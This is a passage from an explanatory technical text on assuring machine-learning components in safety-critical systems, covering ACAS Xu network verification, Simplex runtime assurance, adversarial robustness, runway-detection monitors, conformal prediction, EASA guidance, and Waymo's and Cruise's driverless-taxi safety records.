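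In a trial with 304,000 boxes, the list of failures for the best networks took up about 4 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that implies roughly 170 failed boxes. The list for the original Stanford network took up 974 kB, or around 41,000 boxes, more than an eighth of the total. Better training accounts for the difference. The engineers trained their networks on every entry in the tables. Developers normally try to avoid overfitting, the close memorisation of training data, but the engineers encouraged it because the tables contain every case the network has to reproduce.

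The check module is an unusually reliable runtime monitor because the solvers have already found every box where the network's advice might differ from the tables. SMIRK's autoencoder, by contrast, had to estimate from an image's appearance whether the detector was likely to be wrong. The check module also needs no time to recover from a mistake, since it replaces the bad advice before the drone acts on it.

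The trial covered only aircraft at the same height, flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. The engineers argue that these speeds usually represent the worst case, but that allows for exceptions, so this step is weaker than the rest of the argument. Including all speeds would require about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. The exact solvers needed two to three days for the trial, so the full set would have taken most of a year at the same rate, although the solvers of 2026 would be much faster.

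The related paper *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* turns the ACAS Xu work into patterns for an assurance case, a structured argument much like a safety case. The patterns are meant to fit a standard that an international aviation group is drafting. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has its own guidance.

### Simplex and the moment to switch

The hybrid system is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor and a trusted fallback guard a component that engineers can't fully trust. The classic design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Nesti, Salamini and colleagues apply to deep learning in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system most of the time, and a monitor decides when to switch to a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can verify.

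The monitor has to check whether the simple controller could still rescue the system, but it does not have to detect the complex controller's mistakes. Engineers work out the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller may stay in charge only while every state the system could reach before the next chance to switch is also recoverable.

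Timing therefore determines where the boundary lies. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the trial's speeds, closing the gap by 852 feet every second, and the simple controller needs 20 seconds to turn the drone safely away. (The 20 seconds and the delays below are invented for the example.) The turn must then begin at least 17,040 feet from the intruder. If the monitor checks once a second and the handover takes another half-second, the gap may shrink by a further 1,278 feet before the turn begins, so the monitor must switch at 18,318 feet. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 500 feet, the threshold rises to 18,818 feet.

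Each extra allowance makes the system safer but causes the simple controller to take over more often, which further reduces availability. Designers must also decide when to hand control back to the complex controller. If it returned as soon as the gap exceeded the threshold, the two controllers might alternate every second or so. Using a larger threshold for the return prevents this.

Unlike the hybrid design, Simplex works with a neural network of any size, and engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. They do need a reliable model of how the aircraft move and a simple controller that is safe from every recoverable state. The hybrid design needs no such model for its switch, but it works only because the tables define the right advice for every situation and the networks are small enough to compare with the tables box by box.

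Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) defend this family of designs in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that critical systems may need to fail less than once in a billion demands, that testing alone cannot demonstrate this, and that engineers do not understand learned components well enough to supply the missing evidence. They therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and guarding it with simpler ones. They acknowledge that this is harder for a self-driving car, whose guard must also perceive the road, than for ACAS Xu, whose guard receives a distance as a number.

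### Networks too large for exact proof

For most image classifiers, exact proof of useful properties is still too slow or fails altogether, so developers rely mainly on adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Adversarial training makes attacks less likely to succeed but provides no guarantee. Randomised smoothing provides one that holds with a stated level of confidence.

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked inputs. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes the aim as

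**min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)**

Here *xᵢ* is a training image and *yᵢ* is its correct label. θ stands for the network's parameters, and *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. δ is a change to the image, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner "max" finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer "min" adjusts the parameters so that the network does as well as possible on the changed images.

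In practice the inner step is only approximate. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the error, pulls the result back inside the permitted set, and repeats. The training program then updates the parameters on the altered images. Training with a one-step attack takes less compute, but it left networks vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

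*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formalised this approach. In its experiments, networks that resisted projected gradient descent also resisted a wide range of other attacks. This shows only that the attacks somebody has tried do not work, so the paper was too optimistic when it suggested that the results pointed the way to "guaranteed" robustness. Evaluators now use AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, because developers' own tests had often overstated their networks' robustness.

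The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, which a person would barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten networks from a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. Robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) score between 82% and 94% on these, compared with 99.44% for a conventionally trained network.

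Proved robustness is much lower. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to make proofs easier. For these networks, α,β-CROWN could certify correct answers for at most 35.49% of pictures at the same 8 steps, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell below 58%. The 71% figure comes from different networks, so the gap between 35% and 71% doesn't directly measure how far attacks overstate robustness. But a developer who wants a proof must currently accept a much less accurate classifier.

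Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the winning class cannot change within a radius

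**R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p_A* is the probability of the winning class and *p_B* that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius is an ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "ship" and the other 10% "lorry", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one colour value by 0.64, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.012 each (3 steps out of 255), without changing the result.

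The program estimates the true probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. If 1,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, one could be 99.9% confident that *p_A* was at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23. A thousand runs per image is also a lot of computation for a system that must decide within a fraction of a second. Stronger noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to recognise.

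Both methods protect against small changes to a picture the network would otherwise get right. They would not have helped SMIRK with the construction worker, whose clothes differed from anything in the training images by much more than a few brightness levels.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof is the strongest available evidence that a model rarely errs in its stated conditions. It covers every input in a region, including those testers wouldn't think to try, so attackers can't find an exception there if the property really holds. A proof doesn't show that the property is the right one.

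The 35 refutations in the table above, for example, were of the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks violated it because they tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later considered acceptable, so the error was in the property. A property that is true but too weak would be more dangerous, because a solver can prove it without revealing the problem. In the 2026 contest, four solvers also refuted each of 50 monotonicity properties, which require an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. Whether these refutations matter for safety depends on which outputs should behave this way, and a solver cannot determine that.

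Agreement with the tables is a much more complete property, but any mistake in the tables carries over to the network. The argument for the hybrid design lists this as a possible defeater and includes simulated encounters to test for it.

Sensor error is outside the proof as well. If the radar reports an intruder 8,000 feet away when it is 5,000 feet away, the network can satisfy every property and still give the wrong advice. Local robustness helps if engineers can show that the error never exceeds δ, since the advice would then be the same for the true distance. It doesn't help if the sensor misses the intruder.

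Even if the network gives correct advice at each moment, the flight could still end in a collision, because each turn the drone makes changes the situation the network faces a second later. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* therefore examines the network and the moving aircraft together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, goes further and gives a method for proving that a network keeps a system safe for an unlimited time. Such proofs depend on a mathematical model of how both aircraft move, so someone still has to check that real drones and intruders behave as the model assumes.

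## Runway detection with three kinds of runtime monitor

Unlike ACAS Xu's networks, a network that looks for a runway in a camera image has no trusted tables to be checked against, so its monitors have to rely on indirect signs of error, as SMIRK's did. In April 2026 Dario and colleagues, a mainly French team that includes the aerospace company Thales, tested three different monitors on one runway detector. They measured both the errors each monitor caught and the correct detections it discarded.

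The detector is the first stage of a vision-based landing system. It draws a box around the runway in each image, and later stages use the runway's position in the image to work out where the aircraft is. The team tested only the detector and its monitors, on stored images, so the results don't cover what a pilot or autopilot would do after an alarm.

### The detector and its operating conditions

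The operational design domain requires a fully visible runway with the usual painted markings, in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), with a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and a deviation of at most 4 degrees to either side. It also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

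The images come from LARD, a public collection generated largely with Google Earth Studio. Of its 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) were inside the cone, and the team discarded the rest. The team split the images it kept by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that putting some in training and others in validation would make the validation too easy. This gave 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

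The detector is YOLOv5n, a smaller relative of the network in SMIRK. The team counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70%, whereas SMIRK's tests required 50% on the same measure. Under the stricter rule, a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by 18% of its width. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws any box that matches no runway.

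### How the three monitors work

The conditions monitor runs first, without using the image. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply in flight, and checks six numbers against the limits of the cone. Engineers can verify such simple rules by conventional means. But LARD doesn't record the weather in each image, so this monitor cannot check for clear daylight, which the stated conditions require.

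The image monitor is an out-of-distribution detector. It reduces each image to four numbers:

- brightness
- colour saturation
- entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are
- the amount of edges

For each number, the team fitted a curve to the values in the training images and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers falls in the extremes. It checks each number separately, so it would accept an unfamiliar combination of brightness and saturation if each was normal on its own. The team chose this simple method to illustrate the principle, and more elaborate detectors exist.

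The internal monitor runs after the detector and examines the values in the network's last layer before the output. The team prepared it in four steps:

1. Run the detector on the training images and keep only the correct detections.
2. Record the last-layer values for each of these detections.
3. Sort the recorded values into groups of similar detections.
4. For each group, note the lowest and highest value of every number. These limits form a "box".

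In flight, the monitor accepts a detection only if its values fall inside one of the boxes. Suppose the layer had just two numbers and one group contained (2, 5), (3, 7) and (2.5, 6). Its box would run from 2 to 3 for the first number and from 5 to 7 for the second. A new detection with values (2.8, 5.5) would pass, while one with (2.8, 9) would fail unless another group's box contained it.

### What the monitors caught on ordinary images

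The team scored the monitors with the three measures from the satellite example. For *n* images, let *eᵢ* be 1 if the detector is wrong on image *i* and 0 if it is right, and let *rᵢ* be 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. Then:

**Safety gain = (1/n) Σ eᵢ rᵢ**

**Residual hazard = (1/n) Σ eᵢ (1 − rᵢ)**

**Availability cost = (1/n) Σ (1 − eᵢ) rᵢ**

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training or validation. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and gives the share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong.

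| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Conditions and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Conditions and internal | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Image and internal | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
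| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Without monitors, the detector was wrong on about 447 images. Together, the three monitors caught about 215 of these errors and missed 232. They also rejected about 688 of the detector's correct results, or 39%. The paper also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. Each image shows exactly one runway, so this would imply errors on at least 21.9% of images, which is slightly more than 447. Different confidence cut-offs might explain the difference.

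Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined safety gain of 9.7% is not far below the sum of their three separate gains, 12.7%. The monitors do catch partly different errors, though it is harder to tell whether their misses are independent. But the halving of the residual hazard looks less impressive given that the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, compared with the 48% that the monitors caught. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, down from 20.2% without the monitors.

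The internal monitor did much better than chance: 38% of the images it rejected were errors, nearly twice the overall rate. The other two were barely better than chance on this test. For the conditions monitor, this is partly a result of the scoring. It is meant to keep the system within the conditions that the engineers have studied, so it should reject an image taken outside the cone even if the detector finds the runway, but the scoring counts every such rejection against it. About a fifth of the test images were taken outside the cone, probably a much larger share than on a normal approach, so the 31.1% may overstate how often the monitors would needlessly interrupt a real landing.

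Even when only images inside the cone are counted, the image and internal monitors together rejected about 24% of the correct results and caught only a third of the errors. The image monitor may have been trained on too few runways. If it cut off 1% at each end of its four ranges, it would reject at most about 8% of images like those in training. It rejected 19% of the test images, which show 79 runways, compared with 22 in the training images.

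### Blur, fog and noise

For a second test, the team altered the 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, which gave 33,180 images. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the conditions monitor couldn't detect the change. The table shows four of the 15 results, as percentages of all images.

| Alteration | Detector errors | Image monitor: errors missed | Image monitor: correct results rejected | Internal monitor: errors missed |
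|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% |
| Random noise, severe | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |

At the mildest level of defocus blur, the image monitor rejected about a third of the images. At the medium level, it rejected all of them. It therefore missed no errors, but the landing system would have been unavailable even though the detector was right more often than not.

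Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, had the opposite result. At the medium level it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image monitor missed 85% of the errors and rejected 19% of the images, the same proportion as with clean images. This is probably because defocus blur smooths away edges, which the monitor measures, while frosted blur leaves all four numbers close to their usual values. Adding the internal monitor helped a little, but the two together still missed 71% of the errors.

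The internal monitor was weak on most of the altered images, and under severe noise it missed 94% of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the detector's internal values, which the alterations also disturb. Another possible reason is that the monitor examines detections, so it may have nothing to examine when the detector reports no runway. A confident box in the wrong place is more dangerous than a missed runway, because a landing system that expects a runway would at least detect that it was missing. The measures count each as one error.

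The team therefore recommends using the image monitor to remove obviously damaged images before the internal monitor judges the rest. It considers a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because they are rare. This is reasonable for fog, which the stated conditions exclude, but some damage, such as frosted blur, gets through both monitors. Overall, the team concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

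### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Medium fog raised the detector's error rate only from 20.2% to 26.1%, but the image monitor rejected 79% of the foggy images. The detector was right on most of the images, although they were unusual. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this difference undermines the standard way of evaluating monitors, which is to test whether they can recognize unusual images. A safety case instead needs evidence that a monitor can catch the detector's errors.

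A model's scope is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. A perfect safety monitor would accept exactly those inputs, while a perfect out-of-distribution detector would accept exactly the inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. Retraining the model changes its scope and therefore which inputs a safety monitor should reject, but the perfect out-of-distribution detector stays the same as long as the training data do.

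To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the labels that recorded which test images were unusual. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual images and tested two networks on every pairing. Some of the unusual images showed new kinds of object, some were blurred, pixelated or altered in brightness, and some contained adversarial attacks.

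Even with new kinds of object, which the network cannot classify correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. When the images were altered or attacked, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. The errors it missed were on ordinary images, which an out-of-distribution detector is not supposed to flag.

In service, this share could be far larger. One network in the paper is right on 93.7% of ordinary photographs, so it would make about 630 errors on 10,000 of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test adds 10,000 photographs of unknown objects, all of which the network gets wrong. A perfect detector of unknown objects would then catch 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 photographs show unknown objects, it would catch 100 of 730, or 14%. A monitor can therefore score very well in a laboratory test with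 many unknown objects but catch few of the errors that a system makes in ordinary use.

"Unusual" also has no clear threshold. As Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, the same network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar images in that series would be arbitrary, but anyone with labelled images can check whether the network's answer is right.

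The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Among six published monitors, the one based on boxes of internal values was clearly the best at catching errors, but it had no clear lead at identifying unusual images. Guérin and colleagues also found that they could improve this monitor by leaving misclassified training images out when building the boxes. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these often had unusual internal values that stretched the boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless rejections and no extra computation in flight. Dario and colleagues adopted this change.

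### When a detector can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) show that adding training data does not always eventually produce a good out-of-distribution detector. They use "probably approximately correct" learning theory, which asks whether a method, given enough examples, will almost certainly come close to the best achievable result. They identify a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and prove that in several settings no method can succeed.

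Such a failure can arise when a fault produces readings within the normal range. Suppose a sensor normally gives readings between 0 and 1, and a detector trained only on normal readings learns to reject everything outside that range. It will catch a fault that produces readings of 5 but miss one that produces readings of 0.5. Even a million more normal readings won't help, because they contain no information about which fault will occur. Frosted blur was a similar problem for the image monitor, since the four numbers it measured apparently stayed within their normal ranges. A monitor that measured something else might have detected the blur.

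Detectors can still be useful despite the impossibility results. Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice, and they also give theoretical support for some existing methods. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of success. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples to be enough for every case under consideration. Non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the case, which makes several problems learnable that are impossible under the uniform definition. But an engineer who doesn't know which case applies won't know how many examples are needed. A safety case should therefore list the kinds of change its monitor has to detect and provide test results for each.

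### Boxes with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction instead widens a model's answer until it contains the truth with a chosen probability. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to runway boxes from the same LARD collection. Later stages of the paper's landing system crop the image to the box and locate the runway's corners, and the calculated position becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible. The box must therefore contain the whole runway, not just overlap it well.

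The method needs calibration images that the network has not trained on and for which the true box is known. For the left side of the box, the score is the number of pixels by which the predicted edge cuts into the true box. If 999 calibration images are sorted by score from smallest to largest, a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. There is therefore at least a 92.5% chance that its score is no larger than the 925th calibration score, in which case moving the predicted left edge outwards by that many pixels is enough to reach the true edge.

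The same procedure gives a margin for each of the other three sides. Each side fails at most 7.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 30%. In general, for a permitted failure rate α and *n* calibration images, each margin is the score in position (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up, and

**P(the widened box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α**

The guarantee holds regardless of how the network works, and the network needs no retraining. But the guarantee does require exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to have come in any order. Without exchangeability, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

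Zouzou and colleagues set α at 0.3, so at least 70% of the widened boxes should contain the whole runway. For two networks and two ways of widening the boxes, the measured shares were between 73.9% and 77.1%. They probably exceeded the target because dividing α among the four sides is conservative. By the usual measure of average precision, the original networks scored about 97 and 98 out of 100, but they scored only about 1 when a correct box also had to contain the whole runway. Widening the boxes by an average of only 7 to 12 pixels per side raised this stricter score to between 53 and 57.

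A landing system that may cut off part of the runway three times in ten is still far from usable. A smaller α would reduce these failures but enlarge the boxes, and a looser crop makes the corners harder to locate precisely. The guarantee doesn't cover runways that the network fails to detect. It is also an average over all images, so a system could reach 70% overall by succeeding on 75% of images at nine-tenths of airports and only 25% at the rest.

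Distribution shift is a more serious problem because it breaks exchangeability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 12-pixel margin is enough for 92.5% of images in clear weather and that fog doubles every error. The same margin now covers only the images whose error in clear weather would have been 6 pixels or less, which might be 70% of them. Users cannot tell from the widened box that the guarantee no longer holds. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use, and mention variants designed to tolerate limited changes or attacks.

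Conformal prediction can therefore support the claim that the model rarely errs in its stated conditions, but something else has to check that those conditions hold. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods for building internal monitors. The form that Zouzou and colleagues used would make a poor alarm, however, because its margin doesn't grow when an image is hard to read. The margin is either the same for every image or proportional to the size of the box.

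### What the European regulator asks for

The most detailed European guidance for such systems is the second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its central idea is learning assurance. In development assurance, which is used for conventional aviation software, engineers trace the design back to written requirements. For learned components, EASA shifts much of the attention to the data and the training process. Developers must provide evidence that they have found and corrected errors in that process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

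EASA asks developers to define operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain refines them for the learned component. The more detailed description then governs which data the developers collect and what the system monitors in flight. For monitoring, the guidance asks that the system be able to:

- indicate how confident it is in the learned component's output
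- check that inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both their range and their distribution
- check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- check that confidence stays at the specified level
- record the results of these checks

The three monitors in the runway study fit this list fairly well. The conditions monitor checks the range of the inputs, the image monitor checks their distribution, and the internal monitor gives some indication of whether to trust the output. But these objectives don't limit false alarms, so a monitor that rejected every blurred image could still count as checking its inputs.

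Operators use the records to check that daily use is safe, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents. The developer uses them to look for drift, a gradual change in the inputs that would make the original test results less relevant. Such records are evidence for the claim that a system remains safe in service.

EASA also limits how much an aircraft may depend on learned components. Aviation regulators grade components by the consequences of failure, with level A the most critical. For now, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled examples at levels A or B, because developers don't yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. A network would probably fall into one of these levels if an aircraft relied on it alone to land, but might not if it cross-checked existing landing aids.

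Developers still have to work out many of the details themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the guidance offers little help in turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network and its data. In the runway study, for example, more than a third of the training images in a collection made for landing research were outside the landing cone.

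The guidance is not yet binding, and EASA is turning it into rules in stages. It published a first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. As of September 2026, it had not yet responded to the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment. This issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask every applicant how it will detect and manage declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

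## Driverless taxis and the test of fleet experience

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, so outsiders can compare their operators' safety arguments with what has happened on the road. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had a much shorter history. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. Cruise stopped its public service in the following weeks, and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024.

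### How Waymo argues that a release is safe

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is that a version of its software poses no unreasonable risk when it drives on public roads without a human driver. Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle itself, its driving behaviour or the running of the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each group. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a separate check, the Case Credibility Assessment, which examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence are trustworthy. The paper also describes how the argument continues after release, when experience on the road should increase confidence in what began as a prediction.

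Each new software version must pass a review before Waymo releases it. In tests of collision avoidance, Waymo compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. Few real drivers meet that standard all the time. Other criteria include the predicted collision rate and cybersecurity. Waymo publishes the criteria, but it also decides whether a release has met them.

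Waymo's cars check their own hardware for faults. They have backup steering and brakes, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. Waymo also limits where and in what weather the cars drive, and can tighten those limits for the whole fleet at once. When a car can't interpret a scene, it can stop and contact a remote assistant, who gives information or advice but does not drive the car.

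*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring the cars on the road to check whether they meet the same measures used for the original approval. If they don't, a Field Safety Committee can order an urgent software change, and a Safety Board can decide on a recall.

### The crash record

The latest figures compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last column is an estimate based on the number of Waymo crashes and treats the human rate as exact.

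| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

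The human rates come from police records and traffic counts. Waymo excludes freeways from these rates and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its own crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human injury rate also includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The comparison for serious injuries has no such allowance.

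The choice of city affects the result more. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% lower in Los Angeles. If Waymo moved much of its driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its overall reduction would shrink even if its cars drove just as well.

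The reduction also varied by type of crash. Injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by only 48%, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Their share rose even though they became less common because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, when some types of crash fall by more than the total, the others make up a larger share of what remains.

Other comparisons also favour driverless cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property damage claims were 88% lower than for the general driving population, and injury claims 92% lower. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an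 American research body funded by insurers, judged for itself which crashes would have been serious enough for a police report. It counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles and published the result as *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

This is strong evidence that the fleet has fewer injury crashes than the average for human drivers on the same streets. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for careful drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

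Fatal crashes are too rare for a separate comparison, which would take an enormous number of miles. Waymo instead points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The most serious limitation for a safety case is that the crash record combines many versions of the software. A fault in a new version might affect a few per cent of the total miles before Waymo corrected it. Dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash would not appear in the record. Waymo accepts that the crash record can't establish that a release is safe enough, and treats the record as a later check on the safety case.

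### The San Francisco collision

After the 2023 collision, Cruise commissioned a report on its conduct from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out of their scope.

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began to cross at the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but had to stop in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic.

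| Seconds before (−) or after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing while the Cruise car is accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses continuous track of her. |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. |
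| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It stops, with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

The car had been tracking the woman for half a minute before she stepped into the crosswalk. It correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time, and more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Although the car had predicted the paths of the woman and the Nissan, it did not account for a possible collision between them.

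After the Nissan hit her, the driverless car recognised her only intermittently and behaved as though it had lost track of a nearby pedestrian. It finally braked because something was in the road ahead. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

The car then classified the collision using its record of nearby objects from just before the impact. That record was poor, partly because the car's own body blocked the laser scanners' view of the area close to the bumper, and the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It began to pull out of traffic about a twentieth of a second after stopping. That response may be sensible after a minor side impact, but an error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

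A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. One front wheel spun because her trapped body resisted the car's movement. The car treated this as a fault in its ability to drive and slowed to a stop. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Of the four claims in a safety case for a monitored system, the third failed most clearly, because the car's response to the alarm caused a second injury. The car was trying to pull over to a stable stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman notes that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal. As in the Simplex design, a fallback has to be safe in every situation where it might take over, and pulling over is unsafe when a person is under the car.

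The first two claims had failed before that. The car misjudged the developing danger, and its collision detector registered an impact but misclassified it. This was a common-cause failure, because one weakness, the loss of track, contributed to the late braking, the wrong diagnosis and the decision to drive on. Exponent found no faulty hardware or software. The design was inadequate, so better checks for broken parts would not have helped.

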